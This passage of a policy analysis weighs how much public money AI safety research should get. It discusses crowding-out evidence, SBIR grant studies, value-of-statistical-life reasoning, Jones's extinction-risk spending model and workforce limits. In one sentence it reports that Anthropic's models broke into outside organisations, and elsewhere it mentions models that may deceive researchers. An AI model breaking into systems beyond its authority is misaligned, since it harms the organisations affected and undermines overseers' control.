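The best evidence on this comes from other fields. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Sabrina Howell describes how she and four colleagues linked records of everyone employed on grants at 22 universities to tax, patent and publication data. A cut in federal funding roughly doubled a researcher's chance of being named as an inventor on a patent and nearly halved their chance of founding a high-tech company. Researchers whose funding was cut also published fewer papers, especially basic research and papers in leading journals.

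Howell and her colleagues attribute these results partly to a shift towards private funders. The government usually claims no rights over what researchers discover with federal grants, while companies use complex contracts to keep control of the discoveries they fund. This supports the idea that the source of research money affects how openly scientists share their results. But the companies in the study were keeping results they could sell, which is different from hiding results that would embarrass them.

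AI companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves, as Anthropic did when its models broke into outside organisations. But outsiders cannot count the results a company chose not to publish, so such disclosures cannot settle whether companies withhold other bad news. The argument for independence rests mostly on companies' incentives, and there is only indirect evidence that these incentives have distorted AI safety research in practice.

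Public money would not make researchers fully independent, because a company can still refuse to let them examine its models. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) propose that governments fund their own AI models, which outside scientists could study in detail. They admit that these models would have to compete with private ones or risk becoming irrelevant. Training one leading model could use up almost four years of the British and American institutes' combined budgets.

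### A few donors shape the field

Good Ventures may supply more than half of what philanthropies give to AI safety in 2026. If its advisers at Coefficient Giving undervalue a line of research, people who want to work on it have few other places to apply. And if Good Ventures halved its grants, the field would lose $500 million, which is about five times what the British and American institutes have in a year and more than any existing public programme could replace.

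Philanthropic giving to the field in 2026 is expected to be more than three times the 2025 total, but this growth may not remove the need for government funding. If most of the new money comes from Good Ventures, the growth will do little to reduce the field's dependence on it. The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new funder in the 2026 estimates. Its grants would make the field less dependent on Good Ventures, but because the foundation has a stake in OpenAI, a researcher with bad news about that company may be no freer to publish it than before.

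The objection weakens the case for very large public sums. An extra $50 million would have more than doubled what donors connected with effective altruism spent in 2019, but it would add only about 3 per cent to expected giving in 2026. Governments are not especially steady donors either, as the National Science Foundation's budget shows. The main benefit of public money here is that it adds a funder that makes decisions differently, and a moderate amount might provide most of that benefit.

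### Evidence on crowding out

Public money achieves little if it replaces money that somebody else would have spent. This is called crowding out, and it can happen in two ways. A company or donor may cut its spending when a government grant arrives. Or the extra money may raise salaries without producing much more research, because everyone is competing for the same few researchers. The opposite, crowding in, happens when a public grant makes a project promising enough to attract other money.

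It is hard to tell which of these has happened, because governments often support industries that are already doing well. Private research spending might rise after a grant simply because the industry was about to grow. *The intellectual spoils of war* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2023) addresses this problem by studying defence research, where military needs partly determine how much a government spends. It uses predicted changes in defence research spending to isolate the effect of public money in two datasets, one on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and one on French firms.

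They found that, on average, a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. The effect in dollars depends on how much each side was already spending. If the government and private firms each spend $100 million, an extra $10 million from the government brings in $5 million to $6 million in private research. If private firms instead spend $400 million, the same $10 million brings in $20 million to $24 million.

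Applying this estimate directly to AI safety gives an absurd answer. If AI developers spend $70 billion a year on research (an illustrative figure), it implies that adding $10 million to the British and American institutes' combined budget, an increase of about 10 per cent, would lead developers to spend an extra $3.5 billion to $4.2 billion. The estimate is an average across industries, and there is no reason to expect it to hold where public money is such a tiny part of the total. Even if it did, most of the extra private research would probably go into making AI systems more capable. Such crowding in would help a government that wants more innovation, but for a safety funder it could be a form of capability spillover.

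Howell's studies of small American firms provide stronger evidence about individual grants. The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) pays small firms to develop new technology. At the Department of Energy, officials rank the applicants in each competition, which on average has 11 applicants and fewer than two winners. A separate office decides how many will get money, so the officials do not know where the cut-off will fall when they rank the firms. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should therefore be very similar, so comparing them is almost like comparing the winners and losers of a lottery. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

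The programme has two stages. In 2013, the first grant was worth up to $150,000 for nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible, and winners could then apply for up to $1 million over two years. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) used data on over 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. The table adds the effect on venture capital from an earlier version of the research, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), and from Howell's overview for NBER.

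| Outcome for the firm | First grant, up to $150,000 | Second grant, up to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by citations | Up about 250% | Roughly doubled |
| Employees | Up 19% | No significant effect |
| Revenue | Up 15% | No significant effect |
| Average wages | Up 11% | No significant effect |
| Chance of getting venture capital | Up from 10% to 19% | No measurable effect |

Winning a first-stage grant almost doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital, so public money did not replace venture capital at that stage. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) concludes that the grants helped because firms used them to build prototypes, and the effects were larger for firms that were short of money. She thinks it unlikely that the grants helped by serving as a stamp of approval.

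The larger grants produced far fewer patents per dollar. The average firm in the first-stage comparison had 12 citation-weighted patents, so an increase of 250 per cent means about 30 more for at most $150,000. The second grant added about 20 for at most $1 million, which is a tenth as many per dollar. Even this may overstate the second grant's effect. There were too few second-stage applicants to compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, so Howell compared all winners with all losers, and the winners may have been better firms already.

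The effect on patents also fell by 20 per cent with each award a firm had already won. In her overview for NBER, Howell writes that SBIR awards from the Department of Energy and the Air Force seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. Other research on crowding out is mixed. Howell cites one study of federal energy research that found little crowding out and another that did find it.

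Comparing applicants that won awards with applicants that didn't misses any effects on everyone else. Cohen et al. (2026) argue that the Department of Energy's awards can stimulate related innovation at other firms, in which case the comparison leaves out some of the benefit. It could also leave out harm, for example if the winners hired engineers away from firms that had never applied.

These results apply only partly to AI safety. A new university group with a good idea and no donor resembles a young energy firm, so a small first grant could plausibly add a lot. A grant to a leading AI company, or to a non-profit with several large backers, looks more like another award to a repeat winner. But Howell measured patents, revenue and venture capital, and a safety project can succeed without producing any of them. A project that does attract venture capital may do so because it found a way to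 make AI systems more capable.

Philanthropic donors pay for much of the independent work on AI safety, but neither Moretti and colleagues' study nor Howell's SBIR research covered them. Suppose a government gives $1 million to a laboratory that Coefficient Giving was about to fund. The field gains $1 million if Coefficient gives its money to another safety group, but nothing if Coefficient spends it on malaria. The first outcome seems more likely while Coefficient is trying to expand its AI grants, but that could change if its staff run out of good projects to fund.

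The form of the subsidy also matters. Many American states give tax credits to angel investors, wealthy people who put their own money into young companies. Howell and four colleagues found that the credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18 per cent but did not appear to create high-tech firms or jobs. This was partly because company insiders and founders' relatives claimed the credit for investments they would have made anyway. A tax credit for safety research at AI companies would run the same risk, because a company could reclassify RLHF and other product work as safety research and claim the credit for work it was already doing.

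### Whether governments would spend the money well

A government can avoid crowding out and still waste the money. For example, the Air Force's SBIR programme traditionally asked firms to solve very specific problems, such as finding a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. According to Howell's overview for NBER, she and three colleagues found that winning one of these awards between 2003 and 2017 had no measurable effect on whether the military adopted a firm's technology, or on the firm's patents or venture capital.

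After 2018, the Air Force also ran competitions in which firms could propose anything they thought it would need. Winning one of these did improve all three outcomes. Open competitions attracted younger firms with less experience of defence work, but that explains only part of the difference, because open awards also worked better among firms that had entered both kinds of competition. Both kinds of award came from the same agency and programme, so the difference suggests that better rules can fix at least some bad public funding.

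A less encouraging example is the Human Genome Project, which funded research on the ethical, legal and social implications of its own work. Brundage and Bryson report a widespread view that this research affected neither policy nor the science. To avoid the same outcome, they recommend making safety research part of technical AI projects. Technical safety research is easier to apply, since a developer can use a new detection method directly, but a government could still spend years funding papers that no developer reads.

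Governments also have their own interests. When Brundage and Bryson wrote in 2016, much of the federal money for AI research came from defence and intelligence agencies, and some researchers accepted it grudgingly because they had few alternatives. CAISI's proposed duty to support American leadership in AI could make it awkward for the centre to publish a damaging result about an American model. Researchers who use public money to avoid depending on a company can end up depending on a minister instead, so those who want to publish unwelcome results are safest with several funders with different interests.

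Letting researchers choose their own topics would limit political interference, and the Air Force results suggest it can also produce better work. But the Air Force was going to use the technology itself, so it could see which projects had succeeded. An agency that funds AI safety usually can't judge projects that way, and an open competition would give capabilities researchers a reason to describe their work as safety research.

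## What do cost-benefit models say should be spent?

Economists who have modelled the risk of an AI catastrophe mostly conclude that it justifies far more spending than it gets. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that optimal spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, or about $2.5 trillion in the United States. Such results depend on the likelihood of a catastrophe and the share of that risk that spending can remove, and nobody knows either number well. Even if both are quite low, spending around $10 billion is still justified, though spending several per cent of GDP is not.

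### The value of a statistical life

Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety measure, such as a crash barrier, is worth its cost. This value is the total amount a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life. It is not the price of any particular person's life, since most people would give everything they have to avoid certain death.

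Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or by looking at what they already pay for things like smoke alarms. American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which is updated for prices and incomes, puts the current American figure at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

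The benefit of a safety measure is the number of people it protects, times the reduction in each person's risk of death, times the value of a statistical life. The table applies this formula to 335 million people, roughly the US population.

| Fall in each person's risk of death | Expected deaths prevented | Benefit at $10M per life | Benefit at $14.2M per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 335 | $3.35 billion | $4.76 billion |
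| 1 in a thousand | 335,000 | $3.35 trillion | $4.76 trillion |

At a value of $14.2 million per life, an extra $100 million of safety research is worth its cost if it prevents just over seven expected deaths, which means lowering every American's risk of death by about 1 in 48 million. That is a very small reduction, but nobody can check whether a research programme achieves it.

American regulators disagree about how far to trust such calculations. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing some kinds of air pollution, explaining that its old method had conveyed more certainty than was warranted, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, by the law professor Caroline Cecot, replies that leaving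 out the benefits makes protective rules look worse, because the costs, which are also uncertain, stay in the calculation. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* defends the value of a statistical life as the best way to put a price on preventing deaths.

The EPA's worry about false certainty applies much more strongly to AI. Cecot can point to a large body of research linking air pollution to deaths, but there is no comparable research on how many deaths AI safety work prevents.

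### Jones's model

Jones treats society as a single person who has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and reducing the risk from AI, x. At the end of a period lasting T years, AI either causes extinction or does not. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

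Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, V is the value of life after the period ends, and β reduces V slightly because it comes later. Spending more on safety lowers u(c) but raises the chance of enjoying V. The best amount is the point where another dollar of safety spending costs exactly as much satisfaction as it gains:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending. Jones rearranges this to find s, the share of income to spend:

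s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption of $56,000. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 per cent, the right side of the equation is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, which gives spending of about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

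That is only a rough guide, because both effectiveness and risk change as spending rises. For a full solution, Jones assumes that risk falls along this curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αNx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, and spending could remove at most a share φ of it. N is the number of people paying, and α sets how quickly spending reduces the risk. Jones derives α from ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on the problem, using αN = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

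| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10M | $5M–$15M |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. Jones also discounts the future by about 1 per cent a year, places no value on future generations, and assumes that an extra dollar is worth much less to a rich person than to a poor one.

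The next table shows how the best level of spending changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
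| A statistical life is worth $5M | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best level of spending is below the baseline both when spending works badly and when it works very well. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80 per cent of the removable risk, a smaller budget would remove most of that risk.

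Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges above. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent. When he let the risk go as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP, and the best level was zero in 13 per cent of the simulations.

The best amount to spend is zero when the first dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's approximation, this happens when ξ × T × W is less than 1, where W is the amount people would pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. The product falls below 1 if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, or if either φ or ξ is a fifth of its baseline value.

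### A problem with the headline figures

The baseline result looks too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, using his figure of $85,000 for annual GDP per person. It would reduce the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The cost is about four times the benefit, so this level of spending cannot be the best option available.

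The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones sets income over the whole ten-year period equal to 1 when he calculates what spending achieves, but sets one year's consumption equal to 1 when he calculates the value of life. This overstates the value of life relative to the spending by a factor of ten. Jones's slides from August 2025 contain the same calibration and results.

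Correcting this reduces the best spending in Jones's baseline to zero. In his equation, dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, and he finds that the best spending is zero when the risk is 0.1 per cent. With the correction, a 5 per cent risk would justify spending 8.3 per cent of GDP, the figure he gives for a 0.5 per cent risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

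The corrected baseline's result of zero spending is not good evidence against small budgets either. Jones extrapolates the curve backwards from what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, so the first billion dollars has almost the same effect as the hundredth. If a few promising projects could remove a good part of the risk cheaply, the curve would understate what a small budget could achieve.

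### The case from people alive today

Shulman and Thornley avoid this problem by considering particular measures with estimated costs. They also want an argument that voters could accept. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue that extinction would prevent a vast number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on this argument would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk. They try to show that catastrophe prevention is worth paying for even if future generations count for nothing.

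The calculation starts with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85 per cent chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. An average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

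They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, in their judgement, would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's fewer than 9 billion people, so this reduction would prevent about 181,500 expected deaths in the United States. Valuing each life saved at $7 million, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range in 2021, gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of the discounted benefit goes to people who are already alive.

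These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a fall of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. If the fall is that large, a life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The package as a whole is weak evidence about AI safety research, however, because very little of the money goes to it. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for preventing pandemics. The paper does not estimate how much of the fall in risk comes from the AI work, so the package could pass the cost-benefit test even if that work achieved nothing. On the paper's cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

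Shulman and Thornley also expect the first measures to achieve the most. Suppose the risk from engineered diseases is 1 per cent, and safer laboratories and better disease monitoring would each halve it. The first measure a government adopts removes half a percentage point, but the second removes only a quarter of a point. They estimated that less than $100 million a year was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk. The total is now much larger, so some of the cheapest risk reductions may already have been made.

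### How much risk does a dollar remove?

Jones agrees with Shulman and Thornley that governments should spend more, but their estimates of how much the spending would reduce risk differ widely. In Jones's baseline, the first $400 billion lowers an American's risk of death by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate for the same sum is about 0.055 points, more than ten times as much.

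Neither figure comes from a measurement. Jones acknowledges this uncertainty by letting the effectiveness of spending range from nothing to almost complete success. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the available evidence, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The exercise makes their claim easier to picture but provides no evidence for it. Researchers can measure whether a new method makes a model harder to jailbreak, but they have no way to calculate how much that lowers the chance of extinction.

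Spending could even increase the risk, for example through capability spillover, but in Jones's model it never does. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online forum post about Jones's paper (an OOM is a factor of ten), asks how much risk a dollar removes and points out that people in the field often accuse one another of making matters worse.

Estimates of the risk itself are not much better. Shulman and Thornley note that machine learning researchers gave implausibly different answers in an earlier survey when the questions changed slightly. It is therefore more useful to ask how wrong the estimates could be before a given budget stops being worthwhile. The table shows what share of the risk each budget would have to remove to pay for itself. The calculations use a value of $14.2 million per life, count only American lives and do not apply discounting.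 The largest budget is 1 per cent of US GDP for ten years, or $310 billion a year according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones for Stanford's business school.

| Risk that AI kills everyone | $10 billion in total | $100 billion in total | $3.1 trillion in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004% | 0.04% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 65% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 21% | Impossible |
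| 0.001% | 21% | Impossible | Impossible |

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and thinks a well-run programme could remove 1 per cent of it should support spending $10 billion but not $100 billion. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent could justify the $3.1 trillion, but only if the money removed more than 1 per cent of that risk. Jones claims at the end of the slides that spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify. If that is a one-off sum and the risk is 1 per cent, the money would need to remove only 0.2 per cent of the risk, which seems plausible.

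### From small risks to extinction

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work. Multiplying that value, $14.2 million, by 335 million Americans gives about $4,760 trillion, which is over 150 times US GDP. Americans could not pay that much even to avoid certain death, so the value estimated from small risks must stop applying at some point as the risk approaches certainty.

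As people spend more on safety, they have less left to live on, and each further dollar becomes harder to give up. Jones's model includes this effect and gives a baseline figure of 15.8 per cent of GDP, while a rough formula that ignores it gives 40 per cent. The effect hardly matters for a $10 billion programme, because the programme costs about $30 per American and changes the risk very little.

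Extinction may also be worse than the same number of separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that people who risk their own lives can still leave children behind, but nobody survives extinction. People might therefore reasonably pay more to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies than to avoid the same chance that only they die. Adding up values from workplace risks would then understate the benefit of preventing extinction.

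Growiec and Prettner model how large a risk of immediate extinction a society should accept in exchange for much faster growth from AI. The result depends heavily on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With growth of 30 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the acceptable risk is 45 per cent when the coefficient is 1, 0.28 per cent when it is 1.5 and about 0.001 per cent when it is 2. (The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028 per cent, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028.) Most studies find a coefficient above 1, but they measure how individuals treat ordinary gains and losses, and Growiec and Prettner call applying the coefficient to extinction "uncharted territory".

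### Research is only one way to reduce the risk

Jones counts anything that lowers the risk from AI as spending, including slower development. He compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up almost 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Most of that cost was lost economic activity, and Jones doubts that 4 per cent was the right amount. In his slides, he suggests slowing AI down or concentrating on narrow systems for uses such as medicine. By his definition, a country could therefore spend several per cent of GDP on reducing AI risk, mainly by giving up growth, while its research budget stayed fairly small.

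A newer model deals with research more directly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers during 18 months of very fast progress. Safety research initially gets 5 per cent. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research reduces the services customers receive in that period by 11.5 per cent. The same shift lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent under one starting assumption, and from 25 to 14 per cent under another.

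These very large benefits follow from an assumed link between computing power and safety knowledge. In both cases, the extra research roughly halves the accumulated danger. Gan describes the results as a scenario based on judgements about risk, not as estimates of real probabilities. The model does give a reason to spend early. Safety knowledge reduces every later danger, so a discovery protects more people if it comes sooner.

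None of these models shows which government should pay. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion but notes that Jones does not say who would spend the money. Chevalier suggests that each national government could spend on behalf of its own citizens. But countries, like AI companies, can use each other's published methods for free, and a country with a tenth of America's population gets only about a tenth of the benefit America would get from funding the same research. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the United States alone but would be worth funding if several countries shared the cost.

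## What sums have been proposed, and could the field spend them well?

Proposals for AI safety spending range from $84 million a year for one American institute to a third of all AI research budgets, which could mean over $10 billion a year from the US government alone. About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, too few to quickly absorb $10 billion a year. Smaller increases look manageable, and recent experiments suggest that spending on computing power can also produce some research.

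### One third of AI research budgets

In the best-known proposal, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Bengio and Hinton are pioneers of modern AI, and their co-authors include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

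One reason they gave was that only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. They also argued that training bigger models with more computing power can make AI more capable but would not solve the open safety problems, some of which may need breakthroughs. Finally, they argued that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

These are good reasons to spend much more than funders did in 2023, but they support spending a fifth or a half about as well as a third. The paper does not estimate what the research would cost. It also calls a third "comparable" to spending on capabilities, but if the other two thirds all went to capabilities, safety would get only half as much. Its list of research problems extends beyond technical AI safety to reducing bias and building defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, so a funder could meet part of the target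 by relabelling work it already pays for.

The value of a third in dollars depends on whose budget it applies to.

| Budget | Size | One third |
|---|---|---|
| Target for US federal AI research | $32B a year | $10.7B |
| US private investment in AI, 2024 | $109.1B | $36.4B |

The National Security Commission on AI, an official advisory body, set the federal target of $32 billion in 2021. Actual spending falls far short of it, according to SCSP (2024), an American think tank. If the government spent a tenth of the target, a third of that spending would be about $1.1 billion. The target is also a weak guide to what research costs. A group of senators adopted it in a 2024 report on AI, and Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* that they listed many projects without pricing any of them.

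The private figure comes from CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, and covers much more than research. Private investment in generative AI alone (systems that produce text, images and the like) was much lower, at $33.9 billion in 2024, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A third of that is $11.3 billion. Even the lowest of these sums, $1.1 billion, is about eleven times the annual funding of the British and American AI safety institutes.

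If companies must spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety, the amount also rises as those budgets grow. If research budgets grew as fast as capital spending by the four largest technology investors in 2026, a company that followed the rule would need 77 per cent more safety research within a year.

Such a rule fits Gan's model, in which safety knowledge depends on safety's share of a company's computing power, not on the amount. The model also suggests that a company could raise that share without cutting capability research. A rule that took the extra computing power from customers, mostly early on, came within 0.91 percentage points of the best rule tested that also allowed cuts to research.

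### Proposals with a price

Think tanks have since proposed specific sums, all far below a third of the industry's budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which include testing advanced AI systems, developing standards and monitoring the field. That is more than five times CAISI's current operating budget, which IFP puts at $15 million. Congress mentioned a lower figure, $10 million, in its instructions for fiscal 2026.

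IFP repeated the $84 million figure in a 2026 report on AI systems that do AI research. It argues there that policymakers cannot judge the risks of such systems from open letters and companies' private studies, so the government needs its own experts. The $84 million is close to the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte proposed for CAISI and then withdrew. IFP's figure has the advantage of being based on a list of tasks, but much of the money would pay for testing and monitoring, and only some for research.

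The New Lines Institute (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, proposed spending $1.5 billion over five years, or $300 million a year, on "neuro-symbolic" AI for safety-critical uses. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit rules that people can inspect. The institute argues that the most versatile forms of machine learning are not becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. This is a reason to look for alternatives, but it does not show that they would cost $1.5 billion. The whole sum would also go to one technical approach, so most of the field could not apply for it.

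Congress could instead ask for an estimate before choosing a sum. H.R. 6402, a bill to create grants for safe-AI research, would require a detailed proposal, budget and timeline within a year, according to Congress.wiki. This would take some time, but legislators could then debate a detailed budget rather than round numbers.

### Comparisons with nuclear power, aviation and medicine

Another way to choose a sum is to copy the share that older industries spend on safety. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues mention aviation, medical devices and defence software because developers in those industries write "safety cases", structured arguments that a product's risks are acceptable, and they want AI companies to do the same. They do not use these industries to justify the figure of one third.

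Any such share would depend heavily on what counts as safety. A clinical trial tests both whether a drug works and whether it harms patients. If a company spends $1 billion developing a drug, including $600 million on trials, its safety share could be anything from almost nothing to 60 per cent. In nuclear power, much of the safety spending goes on things like backup cooling systems and trained operators rather than research.

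These industries also know much more about how their products fail. An aircraft maker can test a wing against loads that engineers have understood for decades, while AI safety researchers are still learning how to detect whether a model is deceiving them. An aircraft maker's safety spending is most comparable to what an AI company spends on testing and safeguarding each model. Research into new methods is a separate expense that could reasonably take a larger share of the budget in a young industry than in an old one.

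### About 600 researchers

Critics of large budgets say the field has too few people to spend the money well. A count from September 2025 found the equivalent of 620 full-time staff working on technical AI safety at 68 organisations, up from about 300 people in 2022. The author used an AI search tool to find the organisations and estimated the staff of each from its website. A curve fitted to data from 2010 onwards shows the number of staff growing by 21 per cent a year, which would double it about every three and a half years.

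The true number is probably higher. The count includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, or 85 in total, while a newspaper column in March 2026 put the number working on safety at AI companies at a few hundred. The list also omits many academics who work on safety but do not describe themselves as safety researchers, and it covers few Chinese institutes. Other errors inflate the count, which includes some people at safety organisations who do no research and lists Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

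The next table shows how many researchers each proposal could fund, assuming a cost of $500,000 per researcher per year, including overheads and computing.

| Proposal | Sum per year | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's budget for CAISI | $84M | About 170 |
| New Lines Institute's neuro-symbolic programme | $300M | 600 |
| One third of the federal target | $10.7B | About 21,000 |
| One third of US private investment | $36.4B | About 73,000 |

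The neuro-symbolic programme alone would need about as many people as the whole field had in 2025. To employ 21,000 researchers, the field would have to grow to about 35 times that size, which would take more than 18 years at 21 per cent a year.

But the field could grow faster than it has in the past, since most potential recruits already work in AI. An estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety, and many of the people who write the rest have relevant skills. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted companies to move part of their existing budgets to safety, which would presumably mean moving staff as well. But public funders cannot reassign a company's engineers, so they have to persuade people to leave well-paid jobs or attract students who would otherwise have taken them.

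New researchers also need someone to supervise them and choose worthwhile problems. An organisation with ten experienced researchers might be able to supervise ten new ones next year, but probably not a hundred. Funders need staff to select the projects, and Coefficient Giving already has too few.

### When more money means higher pay

Public research money can raise scientists' salaries instead of output, particularly when spending rises suddenly, because it takes years to train more scientists. Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) used American wage data and found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee estimated that studies which ignore this effect may overstate the benefits of research spending by 30 to 50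 per cent.

The size of the problem depends on how many more people join the field when pay rises. Economists call this the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage increase in workers for each 1 per cent increase in pay. If a budget goes entirely on salaries and grows by a factor of B, and the elasticity is e, the number of researchers grows by this factor:

B^(e / (1 + e))

Suppose a government doubles the salary budget of a field with 600 researchers. The table shows what it would get.

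| Elasticity | Researchers | Rise in average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 100% |
| 0.5 | About 760 | 59% |
| 2 | About 950 | 26% |

With an elasticity of 0, the government pays twice as much for the same research. Private employers have to match the higher salaries too, so Goolsbee argued that public spending can crowd out private research even at companies that receive no public money.

The supply of AI safety researchers is probably more elastic than the supply of physicists was. Becoming a physicist takes many years, while an experienced machine-learning engineer can start useful safety work much sooner. The field is also tiny compared with the AI industry, so recruiting 300 engineers would hardly affect engineers' pay across the industry. The supply of people who can lead a research team is much less elastic, so a sudden increase in funding would probably raise their pay the most.

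Higher pay can still be a good use of money. If a non-profit offers $400,000 and recruits someone from a capabilities team, a researcher moves from capabilities research to safety research. If it recruits from another safety non-profit, the field has the same number of researchers at a higher cost. A funder can tell these cases apart by asking grantees where their new staff came from.

### What happened when Congress doubled the NIH budget

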